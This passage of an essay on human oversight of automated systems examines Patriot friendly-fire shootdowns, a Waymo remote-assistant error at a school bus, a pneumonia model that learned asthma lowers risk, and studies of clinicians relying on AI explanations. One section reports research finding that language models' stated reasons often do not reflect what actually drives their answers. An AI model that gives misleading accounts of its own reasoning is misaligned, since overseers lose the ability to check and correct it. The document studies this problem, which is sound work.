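The first row gives the same result as having no checker. The odds that a track is a missile start at 1 to 4,000. The computer is 1,000 times as likely to give the missile label to a missile as to a friendly aircraft, so the label raises the odds to 1 to 4. An independent confirmation is 20 times as likely for a missile as for a mislabelled aircraft, so it raises the odds to 5 to 1. A copied confirmation is equally likely in both cases, so it leaves the odds unchanged.

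Copying even a few labels can greatly increase the checker's errors. If he copies a share *d* of the labels and wrongly confirms a share *e* of the mislabelled aircraft he does examine, he wrongly confirms a share *d* + (1 − *d*)*e* of all mislabelled aircraft. With *e* at 5%, copying one label in ten nearly triples the number of friendly aircraft he wrongly confirms, from 200 to 580.

The value of a check also depends on how many of the tracked objects are friendly. If the radars tracked 1,000 friendly aircraft and 1,000 missiles, the computer would mislabel about one aircraft, and its missile labels would be right 99.9% of the time. A careful checker who wrongly rejected one real missile in a hundred would let ten through and save at most one aircraft. The Defense Science Board accepts this argument for trusting the computer during heavy missile attacks. But it criticizes the Army for using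 a largely automatic way of operating, designed for such attacks, in a month when nearly everything in the air was friendly.

### The Navy F/A-18

SpaceNews reported that a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16 two days after the Tornado's loss. The Defense Science Board also lists what appears to be the same incident, in which a US aircrew fired on a Patriot battery they believed was an enemy missile site.

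By then, commanders had added a safeguard. They left the batteries in automatic mode but ordered them to keep their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, the commanders apparently wanted a second look at each target.

On 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back from central Iraq to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One battery reported an Iraqi missile, and its command centre entered the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front also detected an apparent missile and concluded that it was at or near the target. Operators at all three places became "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The centre then ordered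 two launches.

Hawley, whose team had read documents from the official inquiries, gives a different account. He says electromagnetic interference had produced a false track, so the computer showed a missile where there was no object. The tactical director at the command centre said, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare the launchers, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. As the interceptor neared its supposed target, it switched on its own seeker, which detected White's aircraft instead.

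The accounts differ on whether the computer misclassified the F/A-18 or a phantom, and on whether anybody meant to fire. The public summary of Central Command's report does not explain how the operators mistook a jet for a much faster missile, but Hawley's account would. If Hawley is right, there was a second awareness gap, about the weapon itself, because the director believed he still had a decision to make when his order had already removed the only thing preventing the system from firing.

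The second battery had its own radar, so its report was not just a copy of the first and belongs somewhere in the middle rows of the table. But both batteries were the same type of system, prone to the same classification errors, and interference could have affected both radars. The operators seem to have treated the two reports as fully independent. Their rising confidence would have been reasonable if the second report had come from a different kind of sensor, or from someone who knew where the Navy's aircraft were.

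After White's death, the US Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, barred the batteries from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. This gave the decision to people with a wider view. Hawley objects that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask, and that the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so nobody learned what harm the rule would have done.

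### What the inquiries concluded

The British board listed eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado. Besides those already described, they included the rules of engagement and the routes for returning aircraft, which planners had drawn up without considering where the Patriot batteries were. Several recommendations concerned the aircraft. The head of RAF Strike Command, who reviewed the findings, asked for a transponder check with a control authority after every take-off and for a cockpit warning that would work in every kind of failure. Either could have alerted the crew to the fault before they came within range of the battery.

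The Defense Science Board looked at the whole air-defence network. It judged Patriot a substantial success against ballistic missiles: eight of nine engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But it found that the links for sharing and matching tracks between Patriot, airborne radars and Navy ships were "simply not there", and that a battery could be "very much alone". It recommended fixing Mode 4, creating safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control over the system's major actions.

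The Army Research Laboratory began its study in 2004 at the request of Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre and was worried about operators' "absolute trust in automation". Hawley, who reported the results, counts eleven engagements by American Patriot units during the invasion. Nine were against ballistic missiles and two (18%) were fratricides. Two losses in 41,000 allied flights is about one in 20,000. The 18% figure is more useful to an operator about to fire, because it measures how often a target turns out to be a friend, but it is very uncertain. By the usual statistical method, two in eleven is compatible with an underlying rate of anywhere from 2% to 52%. The total also combines two different classes of target. Only one of the eleven engagements was against a supposed anti-radiation missile, and it hit the Tornado.

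Hawley traces the losses to decisions made years before the war. Designers had automated what they could and left the remaining tasks to the operators, without working out what those tasks were or whether people could do them. Developers knew that the system misclassified tracks and assumed that operators would compensate, but no test had checked this assumption. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Its board of inquiry criticised training based on "rote drills" and concluded that Patriot was too deadly a weapon for crews whose training had such modest aims.

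The laboratory's main recommendations were to redesign the automation and the operator's role so that soldiers, not the system, make the final decision to fire, and to develop much greater expertise in the crews. Hawley does not consider a soldier who uncritically accepts the system's recommendation to be exercising effective control. Crew training was meant to build mental models of how the system works and where it goes wrong. Hawley later described this training as practice on "tough cases", and the Defense Science Board likewise asked for confusing scenarios with surprises not covered in the briefing.

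The two pieces of advice depend on each other and on better communications. An operator who has the final say but no evidence of his own is the dependent checker in the first row of the table, so giving him more authority does not change the odds. Philip Coyle, a former chief weapons tester at the Pentagon, came closer to the remedy when he told SpaceNews that commanders should tell Patriot operators which aircraft were likely to be overhead, giving them information the computer has not already used.

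Progress was slow. In about 2006, during a test of new Patriot software, the Army tried a larger command post similar in concept to the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. Hawley, whose team took part, reported that fratricides and the conditions that lead to them were still "all-too-frequent" in that test. In 2017 he reported that the Army accepted that the system is sometimes wrong and had added oversight of decisions to fire. But courses were not much longer, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests when events departed from the script. Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army against the automatic mode in 1992, but the test results support him.

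Supervised weapons other than Patriot have also caused friendly fire. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18s over the Red Sea and destroyed one, whose crew ejected. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the Navy's finding that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his team could not help him regain it. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that a surveillance aircraft overhead was having radar trouble, which removed one source of independent confirmation. According to one account of the investigation, the ship's identification systems had been breaking down an average of 11 times a day.

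### Whether the crews were at fault

US Central Command found that the crew of the battery that shot down the Tornado had followed their procedures and rules of engagement. American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that investigators found no negligence and that nobody was charged or disciplined. Central Command blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's transponder. The British board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules but listed those rules among the causes, because they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified. Raytheon, which makes Patriot, told SpaceNews that the Defense Science Board's report confirmed that the system had performed as designed.

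These statements can all be true. The crew acted within the rules and the computer applied the criteria its programmers had given it, but together they still shot down an allied aircraft. Clearing the crew settles whether they deserved punishment, but it doesn't show that their decision was a real check on the machine, and the British findings suggest that it was not.

The F/A-18 case is less clear. According to The Washington Post, Central Command said that no disciplinary action was warranted. But Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it judged that he had enough evidence to abort the engagement after the launch. Hawley considers this hindsight. He thinks the crews in both cases followed their Army training and acted on beliefs about the system's reliability that were widespread in the Army at the time.

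## A Waymo car and its remote assistant, January 2026: the machine asked and the person answered wrongly

On 12 January 2026 a driverless Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin, Texas. Its software prompted a human remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while pupils were boarding. There was no crash.

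The Patriot crews accepted a computer's mistaken picture of the situation. In Austin the person advised and the machine acted, so the car was not a decision-support system in the sense used so far. But like the crews, the car acted on a mistaken picture in place of its own, this time the remote assistant's. It had done what the law required until it received the advice.

### The sequence in Austin

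The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the events in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, the school bus was stopped in the right westbound lane of an undivided road with two through-lanes each way. Its red lights were flashing, and it had extended both stop arms, the hinged signs that require other traffic to stop. The Waymo car, with nobody inside, came from the opposite direction and was the first vehicle to stop.

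Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its prompt, "is this a school bus with active signals?" Before the assistant replied, a fourth car went by in the lane to the Waymo's right. The Waymo then passed the bus with the stop arms still out, and a car behind it did the same, making six vehicles in all.

According to the Reuters story *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (The Star, 2026), the passing cars prompted the question. The NTSB gives the order of events but no reason for the request. The software may have treated the other drivers' behaviour as a sign that it didn't need to stop, or it may have sent the question for another reason.

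### What a remote assistant does

Waymo's assistants wait in a pool until a car sends a request, rather than watching over particular cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Waymo said in a letter published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) that a reply takes seconds on average, after which the assistant returns to the pool. An assistant therefore starts each request without knowing what is happening on the street and has to work it out very quickly.

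According to Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), assistants can watch and rewind live video from the car's exterior cameras and see a three-dimensional drawing of what the car perceives. Waymo trains and certifies them separately for each type of request. It scores them on correctness and handling time, which gives them a reason not to spend time rewinding the video.

The car keeps control throughout and continues processing its sensor data while it waits for an answer. Waymo told Markey that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. The software may also send a request as a precaution, even when it could confidently proceed, so the Austin car's request does not show how uncertain the software was about the situation.

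### One word for two questions

The prompt combined the questions of whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were active. Although "yes" answers both, "no" leaves open three possibilities that call for different driving.

| What the assistant believes | True reply | What the car should do |
|---|---|---|
| School bus, signals active | Yes | Stay stopped |
| School bus, signals off | No | Pass with care, ready for the signals to come on |
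| Another vehicle with flashing lights | No | Depends on whether it is, say, an ambulance or a tow truck |
| Another vehicle, no lights | No | Treat it as ordinary traffic |

Two separate questions would have distinguished all four cases and made a contradiction easier to find. If the car's software had firmly classified the vehicle as a school bus and the assistant had agreed, any disagreement would have been only about the signals, and the car could have looked for the stop arms again.

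The wording has other weaknesses. "This" had to identify one vehicle on a road with several, as the track number on USS Vincennes had to identify one aircraft. "Signals" could mean the flashing lights, the stop arms or both. The prompt also left out what the car had already detected, so an assistant reading it could not tell a routine check from a conflict with the car's own evidence. The NTSB does not describe the rest of the screen, which may have marked the vehicle in question or offered an "unsure" button. Without such a button, an assistant with a poor view would have had to guess.

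The answer was still wrong. The vehicle was a school bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out, so "Yes" was correct on any reading of the prompt. The form of the question mainly limited what could be learned from the reply. The one-word reply alone doesn't show the car or an investigator whether the assistant failed to recognise the bus, missed the signals or looked at the wrong vehicle.

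### What investigators have not yet published

The NTSB established, partly from video, what the prompt and reply were and how the vehicles moved. It has not named a probable cause. Its preliminary report does not describe what the assistant saw, how long he or she looked, or what the car's software had detected when it sent the prompt. The report also does not cover how much weight the software gave the reply or whether the car would have moved off anyway.

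Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, raised two possible explanations for the wrong answer in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, his office's report on seven companies that run automated vehicles, but neither seems likely. The first was that the assistant had no US driving licence. The report says the Waymo assistants without US licences work overseas, and this one was in Michigan. The second was that a slow connection had delivered an outdated view. Waymo says the typical one-way delay from its US centres is 150 milliseconds, and even a view several seconds old should have shown the bus's stop arms, which were apparently out from before the car stopped until after it left.

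Senator Edward J. Markey's planned legislation would set standards for remote assistants' location, connection delay and qualifications, and would require companies to report more, according to his office. Only the reporting rules seem likely to help with a case like this one, and only if they cover the wording of prompts and what the assistant's screen shows.

Much of the missing evidence probably exists. Waymo told Markey that it logs every interaction between an assistant and a car. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had also requested such evidence before the January incident. In a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance around school buses and the criteria by which the software or an assistant decides that a car may proceed. It also demanded all video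 of remote assistance in any such incident.

### When the answer contradicts the car's own evidence

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but he argues in his report that the Austin incident "casts doubt" on this. The doubt is justified, though the companies may have meant a different kind of advice. Waymo wrote in its letter that the car is designed to refuse an unsafe path, and gave the example of one that delayed a suggested manoeuvre because a cyclist was about to cross. A car can check a path against its sensor data, but it is harder for it to check the answer to a factual question, particularly if the software sent the question because it could not determine the answer. A safeguard against collisions also would not necessarily stop a car from passing a school bus, since the car can do so without being about to hit anyone.

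Whether the car should act on a "No" depends on the probability it had already assigned to an active school bus. Suppose, using invented figures, that assistants answer this question wrongly 2% of the time, whichever answer is correct, and that passing a bus with active signals is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly. A "No" is then 49 times as likely when there is no such bus as when there is one, so it divides the odds of an active school bus by 49. The car should move only if the resulting odds are below 1 to 1,000, which means the odds before the answer must have been below 49 to 1,000, a probability of about 5%. If the car had put the probability at 50%, it would still be one in 50 after the "No", and the car should stay where it was.

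The calculation assumes that the assistant's errors are independent of the car's. If the assistant relied on the drawing of what the car perceived, they would be partly copying the car's judgment, as the Patriot crews copied their system's, and their answer would deserve less weight.

When a reply conflicts with strong evidence from the sensors, the software could ask the assistant again. This takes only seconds, but an assistant who misread the scene once may misread it again. Assistants might also learn that a repeated question means the sensor data conflicts with their answer, and change it without looking. Asking a second assistant would avoid both problems but would occupy more of a small staff, and requests can surge. The Spokesman-Review reported that during a power outage in San Francisco, Waymo's cars sent a "concentrated spike" of requests to confirm the state of junctions with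 dead traffic lights.

The software could instead show its evidence, for example a still image with the stop arm outlined. The assistant would then see what was in dispute and realize at once if they had been looking at another vehicle. But if the software has mistaken a red shop sign for a stop arm, the outline may lead the assistant to make the same mistake. Getting the assistant's answer first and showing the image only after a disagreement would be safer, though each disputed request would take longer. A quicker measure is for the car to repeat back the answer it received ("not a school bus?"), as people do when grounding a conversation.

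The car could also stay stopped until the arms fold or the bus leaves. If its detection is right, this adds no delay beyond what the law requires. If the detection is wrong, or a broken-down bus has left its arm out, the car blocks a lane until someone overrules it. In San Francisco, residents photographed Waymo cars blocking intersections. For a school bus, it is still better to wait while a second assistant looks, because most such stops are short and a mistake could hurt a child. A long wait is harder to justify at a dead traffic light, where the car may hold up an ambulance.

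### The recall and the later inquiry

Some Waymo cars had already stopped for school buses and then driven on, a fault Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed on 10 December. Waymo's software includes features to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. A release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Some cars then calculated that they were in the bus's way and drove on to clear its path. Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault and recalled 3,067 vehicles, all of which had received corrected software between 5 and 17 November.

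The January incident came eight weeks after the correction, and the car left after an assistant had answered it, so the cause appears to have been different. Other incidents may have had other causes. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a car in Atlanta that came out on the right side of a bus and drove around its front, near pupils getting off. Waymo claimed the car could not see the flashing lights or the stop sign, according to *Regulators probe Waymo after its robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus*. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* quotes an expert, Riggs, who had examined the Austin cases and found them "not precisely the same".

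Austin's school district had counted 19 violations by the time of the recall and asked Waymo to suspend service near its schools. Waymo declined because it believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. The NTSB has since added another Austin incident, from 25 March 2026, to its investigation, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

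In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had completed the correction. The query, which is not a finding that the correction failed, will assess the correction and look for the causes of the later incidents.

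Most of the incidents NHTSA counted came after the software update, which shows that the update did not end them but not whether they became less frequent. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the correction was complete, and nearly a year passed between the correction and the query. If there had been 20 incidents in the nine weeks and 21 in the 50 that followed, most would have come after the correction even though the weekly rate had fallen by about four-fifths. The real numbers could be much worse, but Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that NHTSA has not disclosed the total.

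Waymo replies that it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). Citations are an incomplete measure, since the first event Waymo traced to the recalled software did not lead to one. An account of what the assistant saw in January probably won't be available until the NTSB publishes its final report. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Koopman expected that report to take 12 to 24 months.

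## A pneumonia model that ranked asthma patients as low risk: correct answers for wrong reasons

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained computer models on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Several kinds of model learned that patients with asthma died less often than other patients. This was true in the records, but a hospital that relied on it to decide whom to send home would have endangered patients with asthma. In the shootdowns and the school-bus incident, a wrong action exposed the difference between the person's picture of the situation and the machine's, but such a difference can go unnoticed when the machine's prediction is accurate.

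### The asthma rule

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount the project's history in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project aimed to estimate before admission how likely a patient was to die, so that doctors could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. Home treatment costs less and is safer for people who don't need a hospital.

One method produced readable rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the rule described a real pattern. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general.

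The models had no data on that treatment. One of the project's datasets covered 14,199 adults, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) died. It described each patient by 46 features, such as age, temperature, blood tests and X-ray findings, but none recorded the care that followed. The doctors knew that intensive care explained the link between asthma and survival, but a model trained on these features could learn only the link.

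The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, which were hard to interpret. The accuracy of such models is usually measured by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. On one dataset, the neural networks scored 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. On the dataset of 14,199 patients, the neural networks scored only about 0.02 higher.

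The researchers nevertheless chose logistic regression for use with patients. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct that by changing a single weight. Nobody had found the asthma rule inside the neural networks, but the researchers reasonably inferred that it was there because the networks had learned from the same kind of records. They knew ways to remove it, such as retraining without the asthma feature, but they worried that the networks might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody knew to look for. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive care, a network might learn that pregnancy lowers risk and recommend sending them home.

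Caruana and colleagues later applied newer methods to the data from the 14,199 patients, training each model on 9,847 patients and testing it on the other 4,352.

| Method | AUC | Can people read what it learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | Yes |
| Random forests | 0.846 | No |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | No |
| Additive model | 0.854 | Yes |
| Additive model with pairs of features | 0.858 | Yes |

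An additive model gives each feature its own curve. It scores a patient by adding one value from each curve to a baseline, and the version with pairs also adds values for combinations such as age and cancer. The total *s* is the logarithm of the odds of death, so the predicted probability of death is 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)). Because the model only adds these values, a doctor can see exactly what asthma contributes by looking at its curve.

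The new model had also learned the asthma pattern, but its designers could delete that term or redraw it. They found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, which nobody in the original project had recognised. They suspected that these patients, like those with asthma, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed this. The finding supports the original decision not to use the neural networks on patients.

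### A correct prediction and a disastrous decision

In an invented example, 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die under intensive care and 15% die without it, while 10% of other pneumonia patients die. A model trained on the hospital's records predicts a 5% risk of death for asthma patients. Of the next 1,000 asthma patients who receive intensive care, 50 die, so the prediction is right.

Now the hospital starts sending home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8%. The next 1,000 asthma patients go home and 150 die, which is 100 more than before. The model had estimated how many patients would die if doctors kept treating them as usual, but the hospital needed to know how many would die if it sent them home.

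Testing the model on more records would not have revealed the problem, because the asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care. The dangerous model would have scored better than a repaired one, whose 15% risk estimate for asthma patients would have looked three times too high. To find the problem, someone had to know about the intensive care and see that the model had left it out.

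### What counts as a wrong reason

A decision is correct for the wrong reasons when the chosen action is the best available, but at least one reason for choosing it is false or irrelevant to whether it is best. Something counts as a reason if the person or machine would have chosen differently without it.

Whether a reason is wrong thus depends on what someone is deciding. An insurer forecasting next year's deaths can reasonably count asthma as a sign of low risk if hospitals don't change their practice, but the same pattern doesn't justify sending a patient home.

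The model may be the one that reaches a correct answer for a wrong reason. Suppose a hospital uses an additive model and treats patients at home if their predicted risk is below 5%. One woman's other features give a score of −2.7, a risk of 6.3%. Her record lists asthma, which subtracts 0.3 from the score and lowers her risk to 4.7%, so the model recommends home treatment. This happens to be best for her, because she outgrew her asthma as a child and her daughter, a nurse, will watch over her. The model is correct for a wrong reason, since without the asthma term it would have recommended admission. If her other features had given −3.5, a risk of 2.9%, the model would have recommended home treatment even without the asthma term, so its error would not be a reason for the recommendation.

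A person can also be right for the wrong reason. A program recommends sending home a man with asthma, and his doctor admits him because she distrusts the company that sold the program. He needs intensive care, so she is right to overrule it, but her distrust has nothing to do with his condition and would have led her to reject good advice too. A doctor who admits the same man on a hunch is harder to judge. If the doctor would not have had that hunch about a patient who was breathing easily, then the hunch is based on the man's laboured breathing, which is a good reason to admit him even if the doctor cannot explain it.

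A person and a machine can also choose the same action for incompatible reasons. Suppose a program recommends admitting a woman to hospital because it attributes her fast breathing to pneumonia. Her doctor agrees that she should be admitted, but thinks she has a blood clot in her lung and no pneumonia. They can't both be right about the cause, so at least one of them has made the right choice for a wrong reason. They will disagree when it is time to choose a drug. If the doctor had thought she had both a clot and pneumonia, the two reasons would have been compatible, and each would have strengthened the case for admission.

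Conflicting reasons for the same recommendation are the easiest of these faults to detect, because the doctor can notice the conflict before anyone knows who is right. But she has to see the program's reason, because a display that compares only recommendations will show agreement.

### Why the reasons matter, and when only outcomes do

One argument against accepting such decisions is that a correct outcome hides the awareness gap. Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, tallied about 27,200 decisions from seven clinical studies by whether the clinician's first answer, the machine's answer and the clinician's final answer were right. All three were right in 63% of the decisions. In another 316, the clinician's first answer and the machine's answer were both wrong, but the clinician's final answer was right. Campagner and colleagues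 associate that pattern with extreme aversion to algorithms. But their tally records only correctness, so it doesn't distinguish a clinician who noticed something relevant from one who simply distrusted the machine.

People can also learn false lessons from wrong reasons. *Don't Be Fooled* (2025) reports that, in an experiment with 160 people recruited online, participants given incorrect explanations by an AI system picked up flawed strategies and afterwards knew less about how to do the task. The participants were not clinicians, but a junior doctor who sees "asthma: lower risk" beside a series of accurate predictions could pick up a false belief in the same way.

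Finally, a decision that depends on a coincidence fails when the coincidence ends. A hospital that acted on the pneumonia model would have ended the coincidence by withdrawing the intensive care that kept asthma patients' risk low.

One reply is that only outcomes matter. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and the philosopher Alex John London has argued that medicine should likewise judge AI systems by their tested performance instead of demanding explanations. On this view, there is nothing wrong with deferring blindly to an adviser that is always right. The reply is correct about a single past decision, because a patient who recovered at home was not harmed by the faulty reasoning that sent her there.

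The comparison with drugs sets a higher standard for future decisions than predicting deaths in existing records, which is all the pneumonia models had done. In a drug trial, researchers give patients the drug and record what happens to them. The equivalent for a risk model is a trial in which doctors act on its advice. Such a trial could have exposed the asthma rule, but some patients might have died.

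Even a trial can fail to reveal the harm if it counts only total deaths. In another invented example, 1,000 of a hospital's 20,000 pneumonia patients have asthma, and the model causes 100 extra deaths among them but prevents 150 among the rest by sorting them better. The trial would show 50 lives saved, and the hospital would keep the model. Somebody who cared only about outcomes would still want to find the asthma rule, since removing it would save another 100 lives.

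The reply therefore holds when researchers have tested the effect of acting on the advice, have reported results separately for the groups whose care it changes, and can expect the conditions of the trial to last. It also requires that nobody use the machine's reasons to learn the job or to decide what to do next. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, takes a similar position on programs that classify bone-marrow cells to diagnose a blood cancer, arguing that a benchmark score alone cannot establish correctness, partly because the expert labels that define the right answer are unstable.

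### Good advice with bad explanations, and the reverse

Recent experiments have examined whether clinicians notice when a machine's reasons are bad. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked alone, and the others saw output from GPT-4, an older language model, in one of three formats. The researchers left the model's mistakes in and recorded how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched the model's.

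| What the radiologists saw | Right diagnosis, right explanation | Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short reasons | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working alone. Spitzer and colleagues think the reasoning helped them judge whether the model was right. The middle column casts some doubt on this, because radiologists who checked the steps should have agreed with the model less often when the steps were faulty. They may have checked the diagnosis and paid little attention to the argument for it. However, a radiologist who reached the same diagnosis independently also counted as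 agreeing, and the researchers did not assign the faults at random, so the cases with faulty explanations may have been easier.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, deliberately created faulty explanations. Eight clinicians in China set insulin doses with a program that recommended a dose and listed the features behind it. In 10 cases, the researchers kept the program's real dose but, without telling the clinicians, shuffled the explanation so that it credited features with the effects of other features. The program's benefit, measured by a score that combined accuracy with confidence, shrank and sometimes turned into harm, particularly for the junior clinicians. The experiment was too small to establish the size of the effect.

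In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians each answered 16 questions about skin disease, then saw a language model's answer with citations. They rated whether the citations supported the model's answer and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians had been wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer in 93 of 121 cases (76.9%) if at least one citation seemed to support it, but in only 17 of 50 (34.0%) if none did.

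When the model was wrong, citations that seemed supportive had the opposite effect. Physicians who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases (92.0%) if the citations seemed irrelevant, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) if they seemed supportive. These numbers are small, and physicians who already found an answer convincing may have rated its citations more generously, so the ratings may partly be a result of persuasion rather than its cause.

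The radiologists seemed largely indifferent to bad explanations while the skin specialists responded strongly, but the studies measured different things. Chanda and colleagues looked at physicians who disagreed with the model and had to be persuaded, and let them judge the support themselves. In the radiology study, many participants probably needed no persuading and may not have noticed the faults in the explanations. A bad explanation seems to make people less likely to follow advice, whether good or bad, mainly when they recognise that the explanation is bad.

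The form of an explanation affects how people use AI advice. In *Fool Me Once?*, Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) asked 85 doctors and medical students to judge an AI system's findings on chest X-rays. When the system was wrong but its written explanation was mostly accurate, participants were 10.1% more likely to agree with it than when they saw no explanation. Text combined with a heat map of the image worked better than text alone, as long as the quality of the explanation matched the correctness of the advice.

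### Whether an explanation gives the machine's reasons

An explanation can be medically sound and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer. Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six language models 150 medical exam questions and had them list the concepts behind each answer. They then deleted each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the deletions changed the answer. The share was lower for correct answers (21.2%) than for incorrect ones (39.8%).

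These figures probably overstate the problem. If two symptoms each point to the same disease, a model can use both and still give the same answer when one is missing. An uncertain model may change its answer whatever the researchers delete, which could explain the higher share for incorrect answers. Pairs of models gave the same answer 81% of the time but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. This low overlap doesn't show that the models had different reasons, because when the same model was asked the same question twice, its two lists shared only 3% to 14% of their concepts.

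Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, conclude that developers should stop asking models to give users reasons for their answers, because fluent reasoning makes a program look like an expert whom users should defer to. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) responds to this kind of criticism by arguing that explanations added after the fact can help clinicians tell right outputs from wrong ones, even if they do not reliably reveal that a model depends on a spurious pattern. The radiology results give this defence some support, but a hospital needs the reasons the model actually used if it wants to find other rules like the asthma one.

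The insulin program shows how an explanation can lose that connection. Its designers asked specialists to identify explanations that conflicted with medical knowledge, then added constraints to make them agree with it. In one example, a combination of blood sugar and past insulin had lowered the recommended dose according to the original explanation, but raised it according to the constrained version. The constraints changed the explanation but not the dosing model. If the same method had been applied to the pneumonia networks, doctors could have read that asthma raised a patient's risk while the network continued to lower its risk estimate. Caruana and colleagues also used medical knowledge to make a correction, but they changed the term that the model used to calculate risk.

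Doctors can check a suspected reason for a prediction without examining the model's inner workings. They can change "asthma" from yes to no in a patient's record, keep everything else the same, and see whether the predicted risk goes up. This would have worked on the neural networks of the 1990s, but only for patterns that somebody had thought to test.

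## Advice from machines whose errors surprise people: what mismatch does to trust

In the experiments on explanations, clinicians judged one piece of advice at a time. Over many cases, people also form a view of when a machine goes wrong, and this affects how much of its advice they take. If one machine makes mistakes its users would also make and another fails on questions they find easy, people may trust the two very differently, even if both make the same number of mistakes.

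### Errors like a person's and errors unlike them

Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, tested this with 596 Americans recruited online. Each participant did one of three tasks, predicting whether a person at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again, whether a defendant would commit a new crime within two years, or whether someone in a photograph was over 21.

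The researchers first asked 305 other people to do the tasks without help, to find out which of the 50 questions in each task people usually got wrong. They then constructed the advice by reversing some of the correct answers. A human-like aid was wrong only on the questions that people had found hardest, an unlike aid was wrong only on those they had found easiest, and a third kind erred at random. Each kind had two versions, one as accurate as a majority vote of the people who had done the task unaided (60% for reoffending, 64% for dates and 76% for ages) and one that was right 84% of the time.

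Participants answered a question, saw the aid's answer and could then change their own. After each of the first 25 questions, they learned whether they and the aid had been right, so they could form a mental model of the aid. During the other 25 they got no feedback, but won 10 cents for a right answer and lost 10 cents for a wrong one.

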